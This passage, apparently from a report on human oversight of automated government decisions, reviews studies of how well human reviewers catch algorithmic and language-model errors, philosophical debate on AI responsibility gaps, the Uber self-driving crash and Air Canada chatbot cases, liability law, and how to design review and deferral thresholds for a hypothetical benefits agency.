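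The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the benefits agency calculation, in which reviewers improve results if they concentrate on stops but make them worse if they check everything. But the studies differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't claim that dividing the work caused the improvement.

### Child-welfare staff who saw faulty scores

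Laboratory experiments often use unfamiliar tasks with nothing at stake. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study experienced staff doing their normal jobs.

The county's child-welfare hotline receives calls about possible abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or that someone would call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

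De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done, using data on 11,802 cases from before and after the launch. Workers investigated 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

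The workers were probably right to do so. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in that range whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

The study shows that people can catch a machine's mistakes even when disagreeing takes extra effort. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, which could itself misjudge the risk to a child, so the study doesn't give the true rate at which workers caught mistakes. Workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases, although some of those may have warranted investigation for other reasons.

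De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could hear what the caller said and could still see the county's original records, which held the correct information. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who join later may not develop the same skill, so a deployer can't assume that a good result in the first year will last.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

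In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They did so for 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

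Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, the researchers compared decisions at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

They also faced the problem of selective labels, because some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail. Since this court also assigned cases to judges roughly at random, they could compare misconduct among low-scoring defendants across judges who released different shares of them, and extend the trend to a judge who released them all. Without this step, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

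In one study of pretrial release decisions, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case where someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

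Conditions in this court made careful review difficult. Judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which often lasted less than five minutes. The call workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, could search records and listen to the caller. The benefits agency's reviewers might do better than the judges because they would be checking documents instead of predicting behaviour.

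Pressure on reviewers doesn't necessarily improve their work. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct changed little. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommendations for leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks a recommendation may change how much a judge stands to lose by making a particular decision. A reviewer might therefore agree with a machine despite her doubts about a case, because agreeing is safer for her if things go wrong.

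### Doctors and newer language models

Medicine has produced the best recent trials, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers and control which AI output they see. An early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether access to OpenAI's GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses. Access made no significant difference, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

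In two later trials, doctors did better with AI than without it, but they didn't clearly beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Other researchers have planted errors to see whether doctors notice them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average,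 compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the three flawed ones caused the whole gap, lowering scores on those cases by about 28 points. Part of the gap may have arisen because doctors lacked good advice, rather than because bad advice misled them. Since no group worked without AI, the trial can't show that the doctors would have done better alone. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to make wrong advice harmless.

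A follow-up suggests that better information can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings came from three other language models, so the improvement may come as much from a second machine check as from better human judgement.

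*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin disease, gives enough detail to estimate both a catch rate and a wrongful reversal rate. In it, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone, and could change each answer after seeing an AI's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

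The doctors clearly benefited from the AI, but the AI didn't benefit from the doctors. The paper's counts imply that it was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by always accepting its answer. Treating them as reviewers of the AI gives these results:

| The AI's answer | Doctor's final answer was right | Doctor's final answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
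| Wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors who reviewed the AI's answers caught 34% of its errors, but gave wrong answers in 10% of the cases it had got right. If the benefits agency's caseworkers had the same rates, reviewing only decisions to stop benefits would still prevent about 1,400 units of harm a year. Reviewing every decision would add about 80,000 units, more than seven times the harm the system causes without review. Checking case files is different from answering exam questions, but the comparison suggests that a wrongful reversal rate of 1% may be optimistic.

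The cited sources made the doctors more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, doctors who were right at first kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and some of the AI's wrong answers may simply have been more convincing. But a deployer shouldn't assume that showing reviewers the evidence behind a decision will help them find its mistakes.

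The format of an AI's explanation also affects the reviewer's accuracy. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

A very low overall rate of harm doesn't show how well reviewers resist bad AI advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after using AI in only 0.6% of observations, but that figure includes all the cases where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. A deployer needs the rate among cases where the advice was bad.

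In 2024 it was unclear whether language models helped doctors at all, but in newer trials they usually do. Doctors still accept some of the models' wrong answers and reject some of their correct ones. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to find. The AI in the skin disease study ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. The same software running on GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly.

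### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

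Green's second argument is that an ineffective reviewer can be worse than no reviewer. The reviewer's presence reassures legislators and the public, so they accept an algorithm they might otherwise have rejected. It also lets an agency's leaders shift responsibility to the reviewer.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. The court recognised that the scores might be inaccurate or biased. It relied on judges' discretion and required written warnings to accompany each score. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if scores may only support sentences that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use them. Scores can improve sentencing only by influencing it, and then the judge's discretion isn't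 a reliable protection against their errors.

Green treats frequent overrides as a sign that something is wrong with the algorithm. The agency should then improve it or stop using it, rather than rely on staff to correct its decisions one at a time.

The child-welfare study is the best evidence that human reviewers can improve results. Workers noticed faulty scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that full automation would have been riskier. Green mentions the study but gives it little weight against the many less encouraging ones. It deserves more weight because it involved experienced staff, real cases and a real malfunction. Deployers can learn very little from an average error rate in normal operation about how useful a reviewer would be when the software malfunctions.

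The bail study can support either side. Most judges made the results worse, as Green would expect, but a tenth of them improved on the algorithm. An agency that can identify its best reviewers could let only them override the system.

Green also relies mostly on research about accuracy, but a reviewer can reduce harm without improving accuracy. If the wrongful reversal rate for the agency's stops were 3% and the catch rate 40%, reviewers would correct 400 errors and create 570, but total harm would still fall by 3,430 units.

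The claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is plausible but harder to prove. Green shows that policymakers treat human oversight as a reason to permit algorithms, but if no reviewer had been available, they might have allowed full automation rather than banning those algorithms.

Green doesn't recommend full automation either. He would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They similarly want anyone who makes such a claim to show what effect the human has.

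This requirement is sensible and follows from putting the burden of proof on the deployer. An agency that offers a human reviewer as a safeguard is making a factual claim about the reviewer's performance, and it should have to support that claim just as it supports its claims about the software.

### What to test before keeping or removing a reviewer

A deployer should compare at least three arrangements on the same cases: people alone, the system alone, and the system with human review. Omitting the system-alone test is a common mistake, and it can make review look valuable when the improvement came from the software. Without its counts for the AI alone, the skin disease study would have seemed to show that people and the AI worked well together.

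The agency should measure catch rates and wrongful reversal rates separately for stops and continuations, using the experienced officials' answers as the reference standard. This takes many cases because errors are rare. To estimate a catch rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the agency needs roughly 92 errors. One stop in 20 is wrong, so it would need to test about 1,840 stops. One continuation in 80 is wrong, so it would need to test about 7,400 continuations.

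Planting known errors among real cases is quicker, but the results can mislead if too many are planted. The doctors in Pakistan faced errors in half their cases, while a caseworker checking stops would see one in 20. People may pay less attention when a machine is nearly always right, and *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that this risk has begun to worry bank leaders. The agency should therefore plant errors at about the rate at which they really occur, keep the normal workload and deadlines, and run the test long enough for the novelty to wear off. Planted errors should also resemble the system's real ones, since obvious mistakes will make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. The agency must remove the planted errors before any decision takes effect.

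It should also test what happens when the software fails. For example, it could set up a copy of the system to misread one type of payslip and see how long reviewers take to notice the pattern. Reviewers who add little in an ordinary month might still be worth having if they stop such a fault within days. But if a weekly automated check would find the fault just as quickly, catching it is not a good reason to have people review every case.

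Results for individual reviewers are worth keeping. An agency with ten reviewers sharing 20,000 stops a year would expect each to see about 100 wrongful ones, enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60% of them from one who catches 20%. That is too few to rank reviewers with similar catch rates, and the top scorer in one year may have been lucky, so the agency should check the ranking on new cases before relying on it.

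If review performs badly, the agency should try changing it before abolishing it. It could give reviewers documents that the system doesn't use, or ask them to reach their own view before they see its recommendation. It could also stop them from reviewing the kinds of case where they make results worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. The agency should test each change separately, because a change that helps reviewers catch errors may also lead them to reverse more correct decisions.

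If a test shows that this kind of review doesn't improve accuracy or reduce harm, the system must still be acceptable on its own before the agency can justify full automation. If the system is acceptable only because a reviewer is supposed to correct its mistakes, and the test shows that she doesn't, the agency should not use the system with or without that review. The agency also can't use catch rates to decide whether to keep a reviewer whose job is to exercise discretion or hear a plea for mercy.

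## Who answers when nobody reviews the outcome

A reviewer who doesn't make decisions more accurate might still be useful if she can answer for them. When a caseworker wrongly stops a payment, the claimant can ask her why, and a manager can find out whether she was careless. If the benefits agency's system stops it instead, nobody has considered the claimant's case, so it is less obvious whom to ask or blame. Some philosophers think it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible, even though it seems that someone should be. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about the same responsibility gap.

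### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes how the machine will behave, and whoever uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to do that. Matthias argues that this division breaks down once a machine goes on learning in use:

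1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to surroundings that its manufacturer never saw, so the manufacturer can't foresee or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The operator can't either, because no manual describes how the machine will behave after it has learned.
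4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what the machine does.

One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have predicted this delay.

Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check each result. He points out that a system used to detect lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist would be unnecessary if every machine came with an expert. This argument is weaker for the benefits agency, which already employs caseworkers who could check the system's decisions.

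The agency's system also wouldn't learn between updates, so the second step doesn't strictly apply to it. But its developers may still be unable to predict how it will treat a particular claimant, and that is enough to raise the same question.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war and considers the machine as a third candidate for blame. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can't predict all its choices. The commanding officer sent it into battle, but she did not control its choice of targets if it really chooses them itself. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, and Sparrow doubts that machines will ever suffer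 in that way. Because he thinks a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

The step about the commanding officer is the easiest to challenge. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands off target, because she took that risk when she decided to fire. He accepts the same for the autonomous weapons of his day. The gap in responsibility he describes arises only with much more independent machines, which he compares to child soldiers, who make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. Software that chooses between "stop" and "continue" is much closer to the artillery.

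### What the sceptics dispute

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify or reduce its risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is still to blame because she was careless. Someone who knowingly ignores a serious risk, or who wants the vehicle to hurt people, is also to blame. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when everyone involved took proper care, and he complains that those who believe in such gaps have not specified when that happens.

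Königs also thinks any remaining gaps would do little damage. On his account, careless developers still face blame, claims for damages and punishment, and only careful ones escape. He therefore rejects the common worry that developers will take fewer precautions if nobody can fairly blame them. He adds that it may be fair to make someone pay for harm even if she was not at fault.

This reply assumes that other people can find out who was careless. A claimant who sees only a letter stopping her payment may be unable to tell whether the deployer tested its system thoroughly or skipped its tests. If the deployer keeps its records secret, it can avoid blame even when it was careless. Königs's argument therefore works best when the deployer has to show that it took care, which is another reason to place the burden of proof on the deployer.

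Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* as a dilemma. If a harm can be traced to a person, there is no gap, because that person is responsible. If it can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, it was a mistake to demand that someone be blamed. The second half is plausible when the demand is for blame, since people sometimes want a culprit for an accident. It is less convincing as a reply to a claimant who wants an explanation and her money back, because she can reasonably want both even if nobody behaved badly.

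Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can be harmless. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no sense to recognise a responsibility gap and not be troubled by it. They disagree partly about what "gap" means. Königs says that if it means a problematic absence of responsibility, his conclusion is that there are no gaps.

*Find the Gap* questions Matthias's first premise. People often hold one another responsible for actions taken without full knowledge or control. The paper suggests this practice is justified partly because it makes people more responsible in future. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency, which can change its testing and staffing after criticism even if no official foresaw the particular mistake.

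### Whether choosing to automate is enough

The sceptics' case suggests a simple answer to Matthias: the deployer is responsible because it chose to automate. The benefits agency can't predict whose payments its system will wrongly stop, but it knows from testing that there will be about 1,000 such errors a year. Matthias says such statistics can't help assign responsibility, because they don't guarantee against a particular error. But a water company that knowingly supplied contaminated water could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know which customers would fall ill.

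The agency's responsibility depends on how it made the choice. If it skipped the tests or ignored complaints, it is to blame for the wrongful stops that proper care would have prevented. If it tested the system well and found it less harmful than the caseworkers, it may not be to blame for any particular wrongful stop. It still owes the claimant her money and an explanation, because it exposed her to a known risk that she had no say in and could not avoid.

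Some errors will surprise even a careful agency. Suppose an employer changes the format of its payslips, the system misreads them, and the fault affects one case in 1,000. The agency makes about 1,900 decisions a week, so if a weekly check catches the fault, about two decisions will already be wrong. Blaming someone for those two would be harsh, but the agency should still correct them.

Choosing to automate decisions is enough to create a duty to explain them and repair mistakes, but it doesn't always make someone blameworthy. Similarly, a conscientious caseworker who makes a mistake may not deserve blame, but her employer still has to put it right.

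A harder problem is that many people contribute to what "the agency" decides. They may include a minister who wanted savings, a purchasing team that chose the supplier, an analyst who set the score at which payments stop, and a developer who trained the model. Each can truthfully say that someone else made the decision that mattered. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It predates AI, and Königs explicitly sets it aside.

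Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, address this question with a condition they call tracing. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use should understand what the system can and can't do, know that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does, and be able to act accordingly. If a manager knows that a car's behaviour is unpredictable and still allows it on public roads, she is responsible for that decision even though she could not foresee the crash. The benefits agency could meet the condition by naming a senior official who has studied the test results and has the power to refuse or stop the system.

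The condition also helps with Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for choices they didn't control. The official would answer for her decision to use the system, given the evidence she had, rather than as if she had personally stopped each payment.

### Four gaps and what a reviewer can do about them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing while the others are present. A reviewer can help with some much more than others:

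| Gap | What is missing | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed for wrongdoing | Answer for errors that she had the time, information and authority to catch |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her reasons to the people affected | Explain the decision, if she reached her own view of it |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and defend their actions in public | Describe individual cases, but not defend the choice of system |
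| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Report patterns of error to people who can fix them |

A good reviewer strengthens moral accountability most. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and can't tell her patient what it is based on. A doctor who has examined the patient and formed her own opinion can at least explain why she agrees. *Owning Decisions* makes a related distinction between whether a person can fairly be blamed for an action and whether the action is really hers. A caseworker who signs whatever the system recommends may have caused an outcome that doesn't reflect any judgement of her own.

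Reviewers can do little about public accountability, because automation moves many important choices away from them. Officials who dealt with the public used to have considerable discretion. When an agency automates, much of that discretion passes to the people who translate the law into software and choose the data, some of whom work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors for US welfare programmes who could not or would not disclose why their systems had failed. A caseworker reviewing one of those systems could have corrected a claimant's file but could not have told the legislature why the state had bought the system.

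The gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs. A manager may sincerely believe that her job is to deliver a convenient product and that its side effects are someone else's concern. Adding a reviewer could widen this gap if the developers test less carefully because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes.

Better explanations from the software don't close all four gaps either. A specialist may be able to work out afterwards why a system stopped a payment, but this doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the error or had a duty to prevent it.

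### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driving seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reconstruct the crash from the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator:

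| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 minutes | The car began driving itself |
| 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The system first detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds | It first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | It warned Vasquez and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took the wheel |

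Uber had not programmed the system to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had delayed its software's emergency response by one second to reduce false alarms. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Vasquez had to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake for long periods when she usually had nothing to do.

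The warning came far too late for the operator to use, but she could have seen the road without it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed, through weak risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures to keep them alert. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as further factors.

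In March 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, although Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez.

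The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had limited control over what happened.

The description fits Vasquez only in part. She had brakes and a clear duty to watch the road, so it was not unfair to hold her partly responsible. But she had no control over the software, the delay or the staffing, and she was the only person convicted. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think some blame also belongs to Uber, for testing features on public roads before they were safe, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests to attract technology companies. They argue that both owed Herzberg's family and the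 public an explanation of those choices. Vasquez's conviction didn't provide one, because it rested on her inattention alone.

### How a nominal reviewer hides a gap

A nominal reviewer at the benefits agency could be an even clearer example than Vasquez. If one caseworker signed off on all 20,000 stops at the pace reported for Cigna's doctors, her name would be on all 1,000 wrongful ones. She would be formally responsible for errors she could not have prevented, and the file would not name the people who gave her so little time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater".

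The caseworker's signature misleads people about who is responsible. Without it, it would at least be obvious that nobody had considered the cases, and people would ask who had decided to allow that.

Even genuine review leaves errors that the reviewer shouldn't be blamed for. If reviewers catch 40% of the 1,000 wrongful stops, 600 still go out. The agency would have known from testing to expect this, so it should answer for those errors itself unless a reviewer performed well below the expected standard. It should set that standard before it starts using the system and record the time and documents available to each reviewer. These records protect conscientious caseworkers from unfair blame and make negligence easier to prove.

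Chiodo and colleagues warn that when human involvement deepens and a person and a machine exchange information many times before reaching a decision, it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. Each exchange does show something about how the two reached the decision, but Chiodo and colleagues consider the trade-off unavoidable. That seems too strong for software that a deployer can run again. If the agency had kept the original inputs and the same version of the software, it could repeat a case with a different answer from the caseworker and see whether the outcome changed.

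### What liability law settles

Liability law can make someone pay without deciding who deserves blame. The broadest recent example is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

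Proving a defect in complex software can be very difficult for an outsider. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the directive therefore includes duties to disclose evidence and allows courts to presume a defect or causal link in some circumstances. These include cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or link is likely, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

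A wrong output does not by itself prove a defect. The IDx-DR eye test missed about 13% of cases in its trial, so a patient whose disease it missed would have to prove more than the error. Legally, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a system that performs as well as its published results may meet that standard.

The directive would also do little for most claimants at the benefits agency. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed payment. It applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so it usually wouldn't cover a deployer that bought its system and did not substantially modify it. Disclosure helps a claimant prove her case in court, but it doesn't require the agency to tell the public why it chose to automate.

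The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have closed part of this gap. It covered fault-based claims and could have applied to organisations that used AI as well as those that developed it. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal on 11 February 2025, and Bauer reports that no replacement is planned. Claimants must therefore rely on each country's ordinary rules on fault. The proposal itself would not have made deployers liable for errors that occurred despite proper care.

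### Moving responsibility away from the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with the moral crumple zone. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. A company called the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for keeping the car up to the required standard, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. If the car signals the person to take over, it must give her enough time to do so, and she becomes responsible again once that time has passed. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

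The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame. This could give bereaved families and the public a much fuller explanation than a private settlement or a guilty plea. But the immunity for drivers covers only authorised vehicles, so someone in Vasquez's position, supervising an unauthorised car during a test, would not have it. The Act covers only vehicles. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

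### The Air Canada chatbot

A small case in Canada tested whether a company could avoid responsibility for its own software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel, as another page of its website explained, and refused to refund the difference.

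Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its chatbot. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, which it said suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

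The ruling supports the view that a deployer can't pass responsibility to its software. But it doesn't bind other courts, and it relied on a finding of carelessness, so it doesn't settle what happens when a careful deployer's system makes a mistake. The tribunal could compensate Moffatt without finding out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or how many other customers had received it, so the public learned very little about the system.

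### When several parties share the fault

Courts may be unable to tell whether the developer, the deployer or a reviewer caused a particular harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from English cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the risk.

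That solution leaves victims exposed if one of the parties can't pay. Suppose a developer created 60% of a risk and a deployer 40%, and the victim's loss is £10,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the victim receives only £4,000. Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can now recover the full amount from any responsible employer, who must then pursue the others. A similar rule for AI would spare the victim from untangling the relationship between the developer and the deployer. It would also give the deployer a strong reason to choose a solvent supplier and keep good records.

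### Explanation and public accountability

None of these remedies requires an organisation to explain publicly why it removed the reviewer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that new liability rules can solve the whole problem "legal solutionism". A risky practice that hasn't yet caused provable harm, for instance, may never reach a court. They also reject letting engineers decide how much risk is acceptable, because engineers may honestly believe they did everything reasonable when the public would disagree. Judges in medical negligence cases have likewise become less willing to let doctors' opinions alone decide what counts as proper care.

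The political scientist Mark Bovens defines public accountability as a relationship in which an official must explain and justify her conduct to a forum that can question her, judge her and impose consequences. A public inquiry can serve as that forum after the harm is done, as one did for the ministers and officials behind Australia's Robodebt scheme, but claimants may wait years for it. The benefits agency could create one earlier by requiring the official who approves the system to publish the test results and the reasons for accepting 1,000 wrongful stops a year. She should also have to answer a legislative committee's questions before the system starts and each year after that. If she can't explain a result because the supplier won't disclose how the software works, the committee should be able to make the agency stop using it.

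## Designing an override that people can use

The official responsible for the benefits agency's system will want her staff to be able to step in before it does harm. An override gives them the power to do so, but whether they can use it in practice depends on which cases reach them, whether they can review a decision before it takes effect, what information they see, what they may change, and what happens if nobody responds.

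### Which cases reach a person

A system defers when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. It can defer by confidence, estimating how likely its answer is to be right and deferring when that estimate falls below a set level. It can also defer by consequence, sending a person every case of a kind that could lead to serious harm, whatever its estimated chance of being right.

A wrongful stop counts as ten times as harmful as a wrongful continuation. If the agency's reviewers catch 40% of errors and wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions, reviewing a stop reduces harm when the stop has more than about a 0.25% chance of being wrong. Reviewing a continuation reduces harm only when its chance of being wrong, q, is above 20%, because 0.4 × q × 1 must be greater than 0.01 × (1 − q) × 10.

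The agency should therefore send reviewers almost any stop, but a continuation only if it has at least a one in five chance of being wrong. A single confidence threshold for both would be badly wrong for one of them. (The calculation assumes that reviewers do equally well on easy and difficult cases.)

This works only if the confidence figures are accurate. If the system reports 95% confidence in 1,000 decisions, about 950 of them should be right. Even then, a system that chooses its own referrals will not refer the errors it makes with high confidence. Suppose the agency sends reviewers only the 2,000 stops with the lowest confidence, and these include 600 of the 1,000 wrongful ones. This saves nine tenths of the review time, but the other 400 wrongful stops go out without review, so better reviewers would not catch them. A misread payslip could easily be among them, because the system may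 extract the wrong figure without detecting anything unusual.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases to a person. It points out that a system may carry on even when it detects high uncertainty, if its designers gave it no way to defer. It suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when, for example, official income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Such a rule doesn't depend on the system's confidence.

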